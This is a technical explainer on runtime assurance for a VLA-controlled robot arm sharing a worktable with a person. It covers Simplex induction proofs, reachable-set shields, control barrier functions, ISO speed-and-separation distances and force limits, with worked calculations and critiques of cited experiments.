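A monitor looks only a fraction of a second ahead, yet its designers want to claim that the arm will stay safe all day. Induction closes this gap. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove the claim as a theorem for a general controlled system. For the arm, the procedure is:

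1. The arm starts at rest, with a verified fallback, which is to stay at rest.
2. In each cycle, the monitor takes the VLA's next command, adds a fallback that would begin immediately after it, and checks the whole sequence.
3. If the sequence passes, the arm carries out the command and the monitor stores the new fallback.
4. If the sequence fails, or the check doesn't finish in time, the arm carries out the next part of the fallback that the monitor stored earlier.

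After step 3, the arm has a verified fallback because the check included one. After step 4, it has the rest of the old fallback, which the monitor had already verified to the end. So if the arm begins a cycle with a verified fallback, it also begins the next cycle with one. It had one at the start, so it always has one. This argument holds however the VLA chooses its commands, even if it chooses them at random.

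In the original Simplex design, engineers verify the fallback controller in advance. Mehmood and colleagues drop this requirement because their monitor checks each proposed fallback before storing it, so even a neural network could propose one. In one of their simulations, neural networks flew 15 F-16s across a circle. Two collided without the monitor, but all stayed at least 1,500 feet apart with it.

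A monitor that rejected every command would also satisfy the theorem, because the arm would never move and so could not hit anyone. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives three conditions for the untrusted controller to keep control throughout: the controller must issue only commands after which a safe fallback sequence exists, the fallback planner must find a safe sequence whenever there is one, and the monitor must accept every safe sequence. Real monitors reject some safe sequences, so some of their stops are unnecessary.

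### What the argument assumes

Each step of the induction rests on facts about the robot, the sensors and the people nearby. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, state several of them for SARA shield, a monitor for robot arms. For the arm at the table, the main assumptions are:

- **The start is safe.** If someone switches the arm on while it is pressing a hand against the worktop, staying at rest is not a safe fallback.
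- **The end of the fallback is safe.** Bumping into a stationary arm is usually harmless, but a stopped arm can still trap somebody.
- **The model of the arm is right.** The arm brakes at least as hard as the monitor assumes and follows its planned path within a known error, whatever it is carrying.
- **The sensors find every person.** Their position error and delay stay within known limits.
- **People don't exceed an assumed speed.** SARA shield uses 1.6 m/s for any part of the body approaching the robot.
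- **The trusted parts run on time and stay intact.** Sha includes both among the properties that engineers have to verify, because a crash in the complex software must not take the simple software down with it. Mehmood and colleagues suggest putting the untrusted controllers on separate hardware.

The safety proof does not depend on the quality of the VLA, which is the main attraction of runtime assurance. The assumption about sensors is probably the weakest here, because even a correct proof can't protect a worker the sensors miss.

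### Checking everywhere the arm and the person could be

A state counts as safe only if the fallback could still prevent a collision. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything but can't be stopped in time. The monitor has to distinguish states like this from those in which the fallback would still work.

Take an arm moving at 1.0 m/s towards a boundary that it must not cross, 0.30 m away. It can brake at 2.5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

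v² / (2a) = 1.0² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.20 m.

The monitor runs every 0.05 s, and the VLA keeps commanding a constant speed, so each accepted command moves the arm 0.05 m. After one more step the arm would be 0.25 m from the boundary, which leaves enough room to stop. After two it would be 0.20 m away, which is just enough. A third step would leave only 0.15 m, so the monitor rejects it and the arm starts to brake, coming to rest exactly at the boundary.

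This leaves no margin. If a heavy workpiece reduced the deceleration to 2.0 m/s², the arm would need 0.25 m to stop and would overshoot by 5 cm. A designer would therefore use the lowest deceleration that could occur and add a buffer for errors in the measured position.

A person is harder to protect than a fixed boundary because they also move. The monitor deals with this by computing reachable sets, which contain every position that the arm or person could occupy within a given time. Thumm and colleagues explain how SARA shield does it. In each cycle, the shield joins one step of the intended movement to a complete braking trajectory along the same path. It divides this combined trajectory into short intervals and works out, for each interval, the space that every link of the robot could occupy and the space that every part of the person's body could occupy. If no link's space overlaps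 with any body part's, the arm may take the step. Otherwise it follows the last braking trajectory that passed. (SARA shield can also permit gentle contact, but the basic version rules out contact with a moving arm.)

Exact reachable sets generally can't be computed, so the shield uses larger sets that are certain to contain them. It represents limbs and robot links as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, because testing whether two capsules overlap is very fast. The extra space in these sets can make the shield stop the robot when it doesn't need to.

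The person's set grows quickly. In the worked case, one step plus braking takes 0.45 s, during which the arm covers 0.25 m and a hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.72 m. If the arm and hand moved straight toward each other, the monitor would have to refuse the step whenever they were less than 0.97 m apart, which would make it useless at a shared table. Braking harder, at 10 m/s², and checking more often, every 0.004 s, would reduce this distance to about 0.22 m, before any allowance for measurement error. Thumm and colleagues report that such shields can keep a robot working with a person about 0.2 m away, as long as sensors measure the person's pose continuously.

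### Control barrier functions

The check above can only accept or refuse. With a control barrier function (CBF), a monitor can also adjust a command. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The monitor then limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive number that the designer sets. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate shrinks, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative. (Hobbs and colleagues give a more general condition, in which any suitable increasing function of h can replace γh.)

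For the arm, an obvious choice is the distance d to the boundary. But the rate at which d changes depends on the arm's present speed, and a motor command can only change the acceleration, so the condition would give the monitor nothing to adjust. A better choice is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v² / (2a)

In the worked case, h = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 m. If u is the commanded acceleration towards the boundary, then d changes at the rate −v and v changes at the rate u, which gives

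dh/dt = −v − vu/a.

Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives the largest acceleration that the monitor will allow:

u ≤ a (γh/v − 1)

With γ = 2, the limit is 2.5 × (0.2 − 1) = −2.0 m/s², so the arm must already brake at 2.0 m/s². With γ = 10, the limit is 2.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the arm may continue at constant speed but not accelerate. Full braking satisfies the condition for any γ because it keeps h constant, so the monitor always has at least one command it can allow.

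To choose among the allowed commands, the monitor solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem in which it minimises a squared distance subject to linear limits:

minimise (u − u_VLA)², subject to the limit on u and the range of the motors

Suppose the VLA commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². The nearest allowed command is −2.0 m/s² with γ = 2 and 0 m/s² with γ = 10. The simple switch would pass the VLA's command through unchanged, because after 0.05 s the arm would have 0.249 m left and need 0.221 m to stop.

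An arm with six joints has six accelerations, and the program can change some more than others. It might bend the gripper's path around the worker instead of stopping the arm. That saves time, but the arm then makes a movement that neither the VLA nor the designer planned, and the designer would have to make sure that this movement doesn't bring the elbow closer to someone else.

### Early and gentle, or late and hard

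The table shows the arm's deceleration in m/s² under each method in the worked case, if the VLA keeps commanding constant speed. Each monitor holds its command for one 0.05 s cycle.

| Time (s) | Switch | CBF, γ = 10 | CBF, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.15 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The switch leaves the VLA's commands unchanged until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. The CBF starts braking earlier and never reaches maximum braking here. As the arm slows, the limit on u loosens, and the arm keeps approaching the boundary at an ever lower speed instead of stopping at a set point.

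Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a braking problem with essentially the same h. The two kept the vehicle in similar regions, though the CBF was slightly more conservative. They point out that a switch can chatter, alternating rapidly between the two controllers near the edge of the safe region, which wears out motors and unsettles people. They recommend CBFs for smoothness.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives almost the opposite reason for choosing Simplex, listing chattering as a weakness of safety filters and heavy computation as a weakness of reachability methods. Both views could be right, since much depends on tuning and on how often the monitor runs. The CBF condition has to hold continuously, but a computer applies it only at intervals. With γ = 40 in the worked case, the formula would allow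 the arm to accelerate at 7.5 m/s². One cycle later, the arm would be moving at 1.375 m/s and need 0.38 m to stop, with only 0.24 m left. A designer who sets γ high to reduce interference therefore also has to run the monitor faster, or check the state at the end of each cycle as the switch does.

For an arm near people, finding h is the larger difficulty. The one-dimensional formula came from basic physics, but a usable h for a whole arm has to account for every link, every part of the person's body and their movement. Every safe state must also have at least one allowed command. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large safe set of this kind the key challenge of the method. They also advise keeping a backup controller for when the CBF's quadratic program has no solution.

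How late a monitor should intervene depends partly on what people will tolerate. For the F-16 system, test pilots flew towards the ground, started a recovery when they felt they had to, and rated its timing after each run. Based on the results, the designers counted a recovery as a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the requirements, in order of priority, were "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". A worker sharing a table with a robot would probably put preventing collisions first, but might lose patience with false stops just as quickly.

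### Thumm and Althoff's shield

Thumm and Althoff (2022) introduced the reachable-set shield for learned robot arms in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*. A reinforcement learning policy improves by trial and error, so training one near people risks collisions. Thumm and Althoff wanted a safety guarantee that covered training as well as use, so they put an existing planner between the policy and the robot. The planner always kept a braking trajectory in reserve.

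Every 200 ms, the policy chooses a target position for the arm's six joints. Every 4 ms, the shield checks the next small step towards that target, followed by a full stop. Joint accelerations are at most 2 rad/s² in normal movement, but the shield may brake at 10 rad/s². Each check takes about 0.5 ms on a laptop, well within the 4 ms cycle.

The worked case shows why the shield needs its own, faster cycle. If the monitor ran only every 0.2 s, the arm would move 0.20 m before the next check and be 0.10 m from the boundary, but it needs 0.20 m to stop. The monitor would therefore have to brake at once, whereas with 0.05 s cycles it could let the arm travel another 0.10 m first.

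Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, with an arm on a workbench and a person whose movements came from a motion-capture recording. The person walked up to the bench and used a wrench. The policy received the positions of the person's head and wrists relative to the gripper and had to move the arm to a goal position. Thumm and Althoff also trained a comparison policy with the same settings but without the shield.

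In the first experiment, which used random goals, the unshielded policy had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes, and the shielded policy had none. Both reached the goal in about 65% of episodes by the end of training, although the unshielded policy learned slightly faster. In about 10% of episodes, the shielded policy failed because of a harmless collision in which the person walked into the stationary arm. In about 25%, it ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way to the goal.

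In the second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal, so the arm had to wait or go around. Without the shield, the policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training. Later it still collided in about a quarter of episodes, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded policy had no dangerous collisions and learned to go around.

The likely reason is that a collision ended the episode. An unshielded policy that hits the person after two seconds can't explore past them, while a shielded one stops and can try another direction in the same episode. A shield can therefore help a policy learn if people are often in the way, and it seems to reduce success only slightly if they aren't. Thumm and Althoff also tried penalizing collisions heavily and having the unshielded policy make faster decisions, but neither improved its training.

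The absence of dangerous collisions mainly shows that the program does what the proof requires, because a correct shield can't fail in a simulation that satisfies its assumptions. Here, the simulator supplied the person's position and the robot tracked its path as planned. The success and training figures depend more on the experimental setup, which used a single recording of one person, shifted by up to 20 cm and one second between episodes.

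### More tasks, and the missing comparison

Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024), in *Human-Robot Gym*, extended the work to eight simulated tasks with the shield built in, using many more recordings of people. They trained policies on six of the tasks. In picking and placing, the task closest to sorting brackets, the best policy succeeded almost every time and outperformed the hand-written program it had learned from. Policies partly learned to lift a board with a person and to hand over an object. None learned to take an object from a person's hand or to build a stack with a person.

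Thumm, Trost and Althoff attribute the failures to difficult manipulation and complicated human movement. But they didn't train the same policies without the shield, so how much it contributed to the failures is unknown. It could have contributed considerably in handovers, where the robot has to approach a hand that a strict shield would keep it away from. For those tasks, they used a mode that slows the arm almost to a standstill before contact instead of stopping it.

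### Safety filters around VLAs

These policies were small networks trained with the shield in place. A VLA usually learns from demonstrations in which no monitor interrupted the arm. When a monitor stops the arm halfway to the bin, the VLA receives images of a situation that may be rare in its training data, and its next commands may be poor. The induction argument still holds, so the worker remains protected, but task performance could drop more than it did in Thumm and Althoff's experiments.

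Common VLA software contains little protection. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the script for running OpenVLA, a widely used open model, sends the model's outputs to the motors without checking them against any limits, and that the same is true of π0, another well-known VLA.

Gupta tested a simple filter that limits commands to a permitted range of positions and speeds. The limits come from demonstrations, so that the filter rarely interferes with normal movements, and it adds about 13 microseconds per command. In simulation, the success rates of three learned policies fell with the filter from 58% to 57%, from 56.5% to 54.5% and from 62% to 56%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the third policy had only 50 episodes with the filter and 50 without, too few to rule out a loss of 20 percentage points. The three policies ranged from 38 to 262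 million parameters, far fewer than a typical VLA, and Gupta tested neither OpenVLA nor π0.

On its own, a filter like this gives the worker little protection. It applies the same speed limit whether the table is empty or a hand is under the gripper, and it doesn't check whether the arm could still stop. Gupta describes it as monitoring infrastructure rather than a safety guarantee.

Other researchers have put stronger filters around VLAs. Gupta describes AEGIS, from 2025, which solves a quadratic program with a CBF at every step, and ATACOM, which projects commands onto those that satisfy a set of constraints. A CBF filter needs a model of how the robot moves and the distance to each obstacle. A VLA that turns images directly into movements doesn't supply that distance. At the shared table, the filter would have to get the worker's position from a separate sensor, and its protection would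 depend on the accuracy of that measurement.

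## Monitoring the distance between robot and person

To keep the arm away from the worker, a monitor enforces a minimum distance. In the earlier worked case, that distance was 0.97 m, calculated without the sensor's delay or any measurement errors. The standard formula for speed and separation monitoring (SSM) includes both.

SSM suits a job with sharp brackets because it keeps metal away from skin while the arm is moving. Walter, Bexten and colleagues (2022), in *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing*, preferred it to force limiting for a robot that fastens aircraft parts because it covers more of the hazards a tool can create. They also noted that SSM stops the arm before a person can reach it but cannot prevent the person from walking into the stationary arm.

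### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance, S_p, is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any moving, hazardous part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- **S_h** is the distance the person covers before the arm has stopped. It equals the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the reaction time and the braking time.
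- **S_r** is the distance the arm covers during the reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- **S_s** is the arm's braking distance.
- **C** is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or other body part can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- **Z_d** is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- **Z_r** is the possible error in the robot's position.

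The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 covers the separation distance for SSM in Annex L (ISO, 2025). The annex is normative, so an integrator who claims to follow the standard must also follow the annex. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) lists the annex's change to normative status among the main results of the revision.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that provides values for a worked example. The system has a reaction time of 0.15 s, the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s², and the person approaches at 1.6 m/s. A single fixed margin of 0.25 m replaces C, Z_d and Z_r. An arm moving at 1.0 m/s takes 0.4 s to brake, so the person can approach for 0.55 s, including the reaction time. At 0.25 m/s, the arm takes 0.1 s to brake, so the person can approach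 for 0.25 s.

| Part of the distance | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.88 m | 0.40 m |
| Arm's travel during the reaction time | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Arm's braking distance | 0.20 m | 0.01 m |
| Fixed margin | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| **Total** | **1.48 m** | **0.70 m** |

The person's travel makes up almost 60% of the total at either speed. The arm's movement adds 0.35 m at the higher speed and 0.05 m at the lower one. Slowing the arm therefore helps mainly because a slower arm stops sooner, which leaves the person less time to reach it. Better brakes help for the same reason. If the arm could brake at 5 m/s², the distance at 1.0 m/s would fall from 1.48 m to 1.06 m, and 0.32 m of that reduction would come from the person travelling less far.

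A faster sensor also helps. When the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, each tenth of a second of delay adds 0.26 m, because the arm and the person approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s. The difference between 1.48 m and the earlier 0.97 m consists of 0.26 m from a reaction time 0.1 s longer and 0.25 m from the margin.

The monitor can also use the formula in reverse, measuring the distance d and calculating how fast the arm may move towards the person. With reaction time T, deceleration a, a person's speed of v_h and the fixed margin C, the limit is

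v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

At a distance of 1.0 m, the arm may approach at up to 0.56 m/s. The speed limit reaches zero at 0.49 m, because the person could cover 0.24 m during the reaction time and the remaining 0.25 m is the margin. The worker's hands are often closer to the gripper than that, so with these values the arm would be stopped for much of the shift.

### The approach speed in ISO 13855

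The 1.6 m/s is a walking speed from ISO 13855, the general standard on where to place light curtains, scanners and other safeguards. ISO (2024) published the current, third edition in November 2024. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the standard's speeds for walking (1.6 m/s) and for the upper limbs (2.0 m/s). A designer who calculates with 2.0 m/s and gets a distance of more than 0.5 m may recalculate with 1.6 m/s, but the final distance must be at least 0.5 m.

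At the shared table the worker mostly reaches and seldom walks, so 2.0 m/s seems the more natural choice. It would raise the two distances to 1.70 m and 0.80 m. Both exceed 0.5 m, so the rule would let the designer go back to 1.6 m/s and the original distances. The rule likely exists because an arm can only reach so far. Walter and colleagues note, in discussing SSM, that a hand can briefly move faster than 2 m/s but soon runs out of reach unless the torso follows. The formula does not include that limit and treats every part of the body alike.

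The integrator of a robot cell has to start from Annex L of ISO 10218-2, because that standard takes precedence over ISO 13855. Sources on speed and separation monitoring (SSM) do not fully agree on what speed to assume for the person. Walter and colleagues give 2 m/s as the stipulated value, while Parma and colleagues and *Safe physical HRI* use 1.6 m/s. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a test protocol from a European robot-safety project, also assumes 1.6 m/s, straight towards the robot, whenever the system cannot safely monitor the person's actual speed. Over 0.55 s, a hand moving at 2.0 m/s covers 0.22 m more than one at 1.6 m/s, which would use up nearly the whole margin.

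People can move faster than either speed. ISO describes the values as "time tested and proven in practical experience" and excludes running, jumping and falling from the standard. A worker who trips and falls towards the bench may therefore reach the arm before it stops, even if every part of the system works as designed. If such a fall is realistic at this workplace, the risk assessment has to address it separately.

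### Fixed zones and moving zones

In the simplest form of SSM, which is static, the integrator calculates the required distance once, sets a fixed zone around the robot, and has a scanner stop the arm when somebody enters. The ISO 13855 formula for a fixed safeguard includes the person's travel, the intrusion distance (which the 2024 edition renames "reaching distance") and supplements for factors such as measurement error. It has no term for the robot's travel because the distance is measured from the edge of the hazard zone, which already includes everywhere the moving parts can go.

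For a conventional program, the hazard zone can be small. If the arm only swings between the bin and the tray, the integrator can work out all the space it might sweep through, including while braking, and place light curtains around it. Walter and colleagues call this straightforward. With a VLA, the hazard zone is the arm's whole reach, unless safety-rated limits keep the arm to part of it. Suppose the arm reaches 0.8 m from its base and never exceeds 1.0 m/s. The worker's travel and the margin add 1.13 m, which would keep the worker 1.93 m from the base, too far to inspect brackets at the same bench.

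Many cells surround the fixed zone with a second one in which the robot slows down. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a horizontal laser scanner with an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed when the warning field is clear, slows linearly as a person approaches, and stops when they enter the protective field. If the two boundaries were 0.49 m and 1.48 m from the arm, this rule would allow 0.52 m/s when the person is 1.0 m away, compared with 0.56 m/s under the full formula. The linear rule is slightly slower than the formula everywhere between the boundaries, but it is very easy to check.

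In dynamic SSM, the monitor recalculates the required distance while the robot works, so the zone moves with the arm and shrinks when the arm slows down. *An experimental evaluation of robot stopping approaches for improving fluency* tested this on a seven-joint Franka Emika arm with 27 volunteers, who walked along set paths that repeatedly took them into the robot's workspace. A supervisory controller calculated the arm's stopping time and stopped it if the volumes enclosing the person and the robot were about to meet. Adjusting zone sizes during movement made the collaboration significantly more fluent.

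The arm had time to work between the walkers' visits, but the worker at the table stays there. Dynamic SSM would still help, for instance when the gripper is at the far end of the bin, though recalculating the arm's speed cannot bring the standard distance below 0.49 m.

### What an unplanned path adds

Dynamic SSM also requires predicting the arm's motion during the reaction time. Walter and colleagues use the arm's current speed in the formula, provided that this speed is "known and ensured". A planned path can meet this condition because the controller already has the next second of movement. A VLA has no such plan. In the usual arrangement, described in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), it outputs only a short sequence of small gripper movements at a time, and the next sequence may be quite different.

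Suppose the arm is approaching at 1.0 m/s when the worker reaches out, and the VLA accelerates it at 2.5 m/s² throughout the 0.15 s reaction time. The arm is then moving at 1.375 m/s when it starts to brake and takes 0.55 s to stop, so the required distance rises from 1.48 m to 1.93 m. Changes of direction have a similar effect. An arm moving sideways isn't approaching the worker, so the formula gives a required distance of only 0.49 m. If the VLA turned the arm towards the worker at the same acceleration, the required distance would be 0.79 m.

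According to Pilz, the formula for moving hazards in the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 includes the machine's possible acceleration while the safety control system responds. The integrator can avoid most of the extra distance this adds by giving the arm a safety-rated speed limit, which ISO lists among the safety functions in ISO 10218-2. With a limit of 0.25 m/s, a distance of 0.70 m is enough whatever the VLA commands, but sorting takes longer. A runtime monitor slows sorting less. If the arm carries out only commands that the monitor has already checked, the distance can be calculated from the arm's next movement instead of the worst possible one.

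Braking distance is also harder to determine for a VLA. It depends on the load, the speed and how far the arm is extended, and manufacturers publish tables of worst-case values for a few combinations. Walter and colleagues look up the entry for the arm's current state, then mark, in a grid of small cubes, all the space the arm could sweep through while stopping. An emergency stop with the mechanical brakes can pull the arm off its intended path, so they include every combination of braking distances for the individual joints, which makes the volume larger than for an ideal stop. Their method starts from a pre-planned path, though they suggest it could handle sensor-guided movement by sampling the possible paths, which would take much more computation.

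### Predicting the closest approach

The standard formula lowers productivity because it always allows for a person walking straight at the arm. Parma and colleagues tried to recover some of that productivity by measuring what the person is doing and using a control barrier function (CBF) built from a prediction.

In every cycle, their controller assumes that the arm will continue at its present speed for the 0.15 s reaction time and then brake to a stop, and that the person's acceleration will stay constant. From these two movements it calculates the smallest distance between the arm and the person before the arm stops. The barrier function, h, is that distance minus 0.25 m. The smallest distance can occur at the start, at the end, or in between, when the gap stops shrinking and begins to grow.

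The required distance differs from the standard formula's when a hand is already slowing down. If a hand moves towards the arm at 0.8 m/s while decelerating at 2 m/s², and the arm approaches at 1.0 m/s, the gap between them is predicted to close by about 0.50 m, whereas the standard formula allows for 1.23 m. The arm could therefore keep its speed at a distance of 0.75 m, about half the usual 1.48 m.

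Parma and colleagues tested two controllers that use this function. The simpler one, a filter, picks the permitted acceleration closest to the one that would keep the arm on its planned path, and may push the arm well off that path to avoid a person. The other, a task-scaling controller, can also slow the whole task down, and must keep each joint within a set deviation from the plan. For comparison, they ran a standard limiter that keeps the arm on the path and reduces its speed according to the v_max formula.

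In simulation, each method repeated the same pick-and-place movements for 15,000 seconds, just over four hours, next to the same recorded person.

| | Task scaling | Simpler filter | Standard limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 789 | 994 | 41 |
| Average time per lap | 19 s | 15 s | 366 s |
| Waypoints reached | 92.91% | 62.91% | 100% |
| Average speed relative to the plan | 81% | not applicable | 15% |

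The simpler filter completed the most laps, but it missed more than a third of the arm's waypoints, and its detours took the arm into the person's working area. The lap count overstates how much work the arm did, because a gripper can't pick up parts it doesn't reach. Task scaling looks much more useful, although it missed 7% of waypoints, which would also be a nuisance in bracket sorting if those points were grasps.

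With the standard limiter, a lap took six minutes. This result probably depends heavily on how close the recorded person stayed to the robot, since the limiter reaches zero speed at 0.49 m. The limiter was also at a disadvantage because it assumed an approach at 1.6 m/s, whereas the new controllers used measured motion, and because it could not leave its path. Parma and colleagues did not test a limiter that stays on the path but uses measured motion, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the prediction. The recorded person also could not react to the robot, whereas a real worker might step back from a swerving arm or lean in to see why it has stopped.

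They also ran the controllers on a real, ceiling-mounted UR10e, an industrial arm from Universal Robots. A stereo camera located 18 points on the person's body, and a combined radar and camera sensor also checked the person's position. Whether such sensors are good enough for a safety function is a separate problem. Task scaling kept the arm closer to its planned path than the simpler filter did, with an average error of 1.1 cm compared with 2.3 cm. In simulation, the errors were 1.4 cm and 3.8 cm.

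Task scaling would be hard to combine with a VLA, because it slows the robot along a planned path, and a VLA supplies only the next short piece of that path. The simpler filter avoids this problem because it can work from one command at a time.

### The guarantee and the data

Parma and colleagues conclude that their approach "mathematically guarantees safety", but their measurements show that this is true only under conditions that the real test did not always meet.

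A CBF is meant to keep h from becoming negative, but in the test on the real arm h was sometimes negative. During some of these periods the arm was already retreating from the person, as it should, but during others it was still moving towards them, which Parma and colleagues describe as potentially hazardous. A negative h means that the predicted smallest distance has fallen below 0.25 m, not that the arm has hit the person, and the arm was braking or starting to turn away at the time.

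Parma and colleagues explain that the person's movement reduced h faster than the arm could respond, because the arm's acceleration is limited. The theory guarantees a non-negative h only if the arm always has a command that satisfies the condition, and when a person suddenly speeds up, there may be no such command.

The safety of the separation distance depends heavily on how the monitor predicts the worker will move. If the worker's hand is at rest and the monitor predicts it will stay there, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s can come within 0.60 m before the monitor triggers a stop. Suppose the hand then suddenly moves toward the arm at 1.6 m/s. The arm continues for 0.15 s before braking, and the hand meets it less than 0.1 s after braking begins, while the arm is still moving at about 0.8 m/s. With the standard distance of 1.48 m, the same movement would have left a gap of 0.25 m.

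Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the 0.25 m margin to cover such errors. Covering this one completely would add 0.88 m to the margin and bring the required distance back to 1.48 m. The prediction shortens the required distance because it rules out some movements a person could make. That may be defensible, since a real hand takes time to reach 1.6 m/s, and a well-supported limit on human acceleration could justify an intermediate distance. Parma and colleagues do not set such a limit. They chose the controllers' settings with an optimisation program that favoured speed and penalised tracking errors and safety violations, so it weighed violations against speed and tracking accuracy.

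The second gap in the guarantee is timing. The controller has to solve an optimisation problem every 2 ms, and it did not finish in 0.0004% of cycles. At 500 cycles a second, that is about seven missed deadlines an hour. One miss matters little, because an arm at 1.0 m/s moves 2 mm in one cycle. Several in a row would matter more, but Parma and colleagues do not report whether the misses were clustered. Their solver was a Python program on a fast desktop processor, and a low average miss rate there does not limit how long the worst delay could be. ISO 13855 defines response time as a maximum for this reason, and according to Pilz, designers who measure the overall response time have to use the highest of ten measurements.

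The controller's response to a missed deadline is easier to criticise. When the optimisation problem has no solution, the controller brakes as hard as it can, but when the solution is late, it repeats the previous command, even if that command was accelerating the arm towards the worker. Thumm and Althoff's reachable-set shield avoids this by always keeping a checked braking movement in reserve. Parma and colleagues' controller could also brake after a missed deadline, and this would hardly affect productivity because 2 ms of braking at 2.5 m/s² slows the arm by only 5 mm/s.

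## Limiting the energy and force of contact

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) would keep the arm stopped for much of the shift because the worker's hands are often close to it. Power and force limiting (PFL) would let the arm keep working at this range. How gentle a contact must be depends on the part of the body touched, the shape of the tool and whether the person can move away.

### Clamped and free contact

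If the gripper hits a hand in mid-air, the hand recoils, and part of the arm's energy goes into moving it. This is called unconstrained, or free, contact. If the hand is resting on the worktop when the gripper comes down, it can't recoil, so its tissue has to absorb all of the energy. This is called constrained, or clamped, contact, and it can also happen when a hand is caught between two of the arm's own links.

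ISO/TS 15066 also classifies contact by duration, as transient for the first 0.5 s and quasi-static after that. The transient force depends mostly on how heavy and fast the arm is, and the quasi-static force on how hard the motors press. A free hand has usually moved away within 0.5 s, so sustained pressing mainly endangers a clamped hand.

### Where the limits come from

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 mark the onset of pain, which normally comes before injury. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces them to two German sources. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which each place began to hurt. The German accident insurers had earlier published their own recommendations. Both sources dealt only with slow, sustained contact, so the specification doubles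 the values for impacts, except on the face and skull.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's forces, stiffnesses and masses. Thumm and colleagues take the energies below from the final draft of ISO 10218-2, and the impact forces follow from the doubling rule.

| Body region | Sustained force (N) | Impact force (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Impact energy (J) |
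|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.11 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 300 | 30 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 320 | 40 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.49 |

Stiffness is the force needed to compress the tissue by a millimetre. Effective mass is the body mass that a blow sets in motion. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it.

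The energies come from treating the tissue as a spring of stiffness k, which stores F²/(2k) when a force F compresses it. For the lower arm, this gives 1.28 J, in line with the table. For the face, the permitted force of 65 N gives 0.028 J, about a quarter of the listed 0.11 J, which corresponds to almost twice that force. Using the energy limit instead of the force limit would therefore let the arm hit a face about twice as fast. Thumm and colleagues took the energy from the draft standard, so the discrepancy probably began there.

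A force limit alone gives little protection against sharp objects, because the same force hurts more when it acts on a smaller area. The specification therefore also limits pressure. According to Zanella and colleagues, the tabulated forces usually assume a contact area of no more than 1 cm², and where pressure is the tighter limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the area. In that case, if a bracket touched the skin over 0.1 cm² instead of 1 cm², the arm could move only a tenth as fast. The specification has no figures for really sharp edges. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in *ISO/TS 15066* that the specification covers only blunt contact and instructs designers to avoid sharp contact altogether.

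### From a force limit to a speed limit

To turn these limits into a speed, the specification models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot, with mass m_R and speed v, runs into a body part with mass m_H that is initially at rest. The spring, with stiffness k, represents the tissue. It compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). At that moment the spring holds all the kinetic energy that the masses have lost:

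T = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring that holds energy T pushes back with a force

F = √(2kT) = v √(μk).

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) notes that the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, one without rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that the result holds without this assumption, because the force peaks before any rebound begins.

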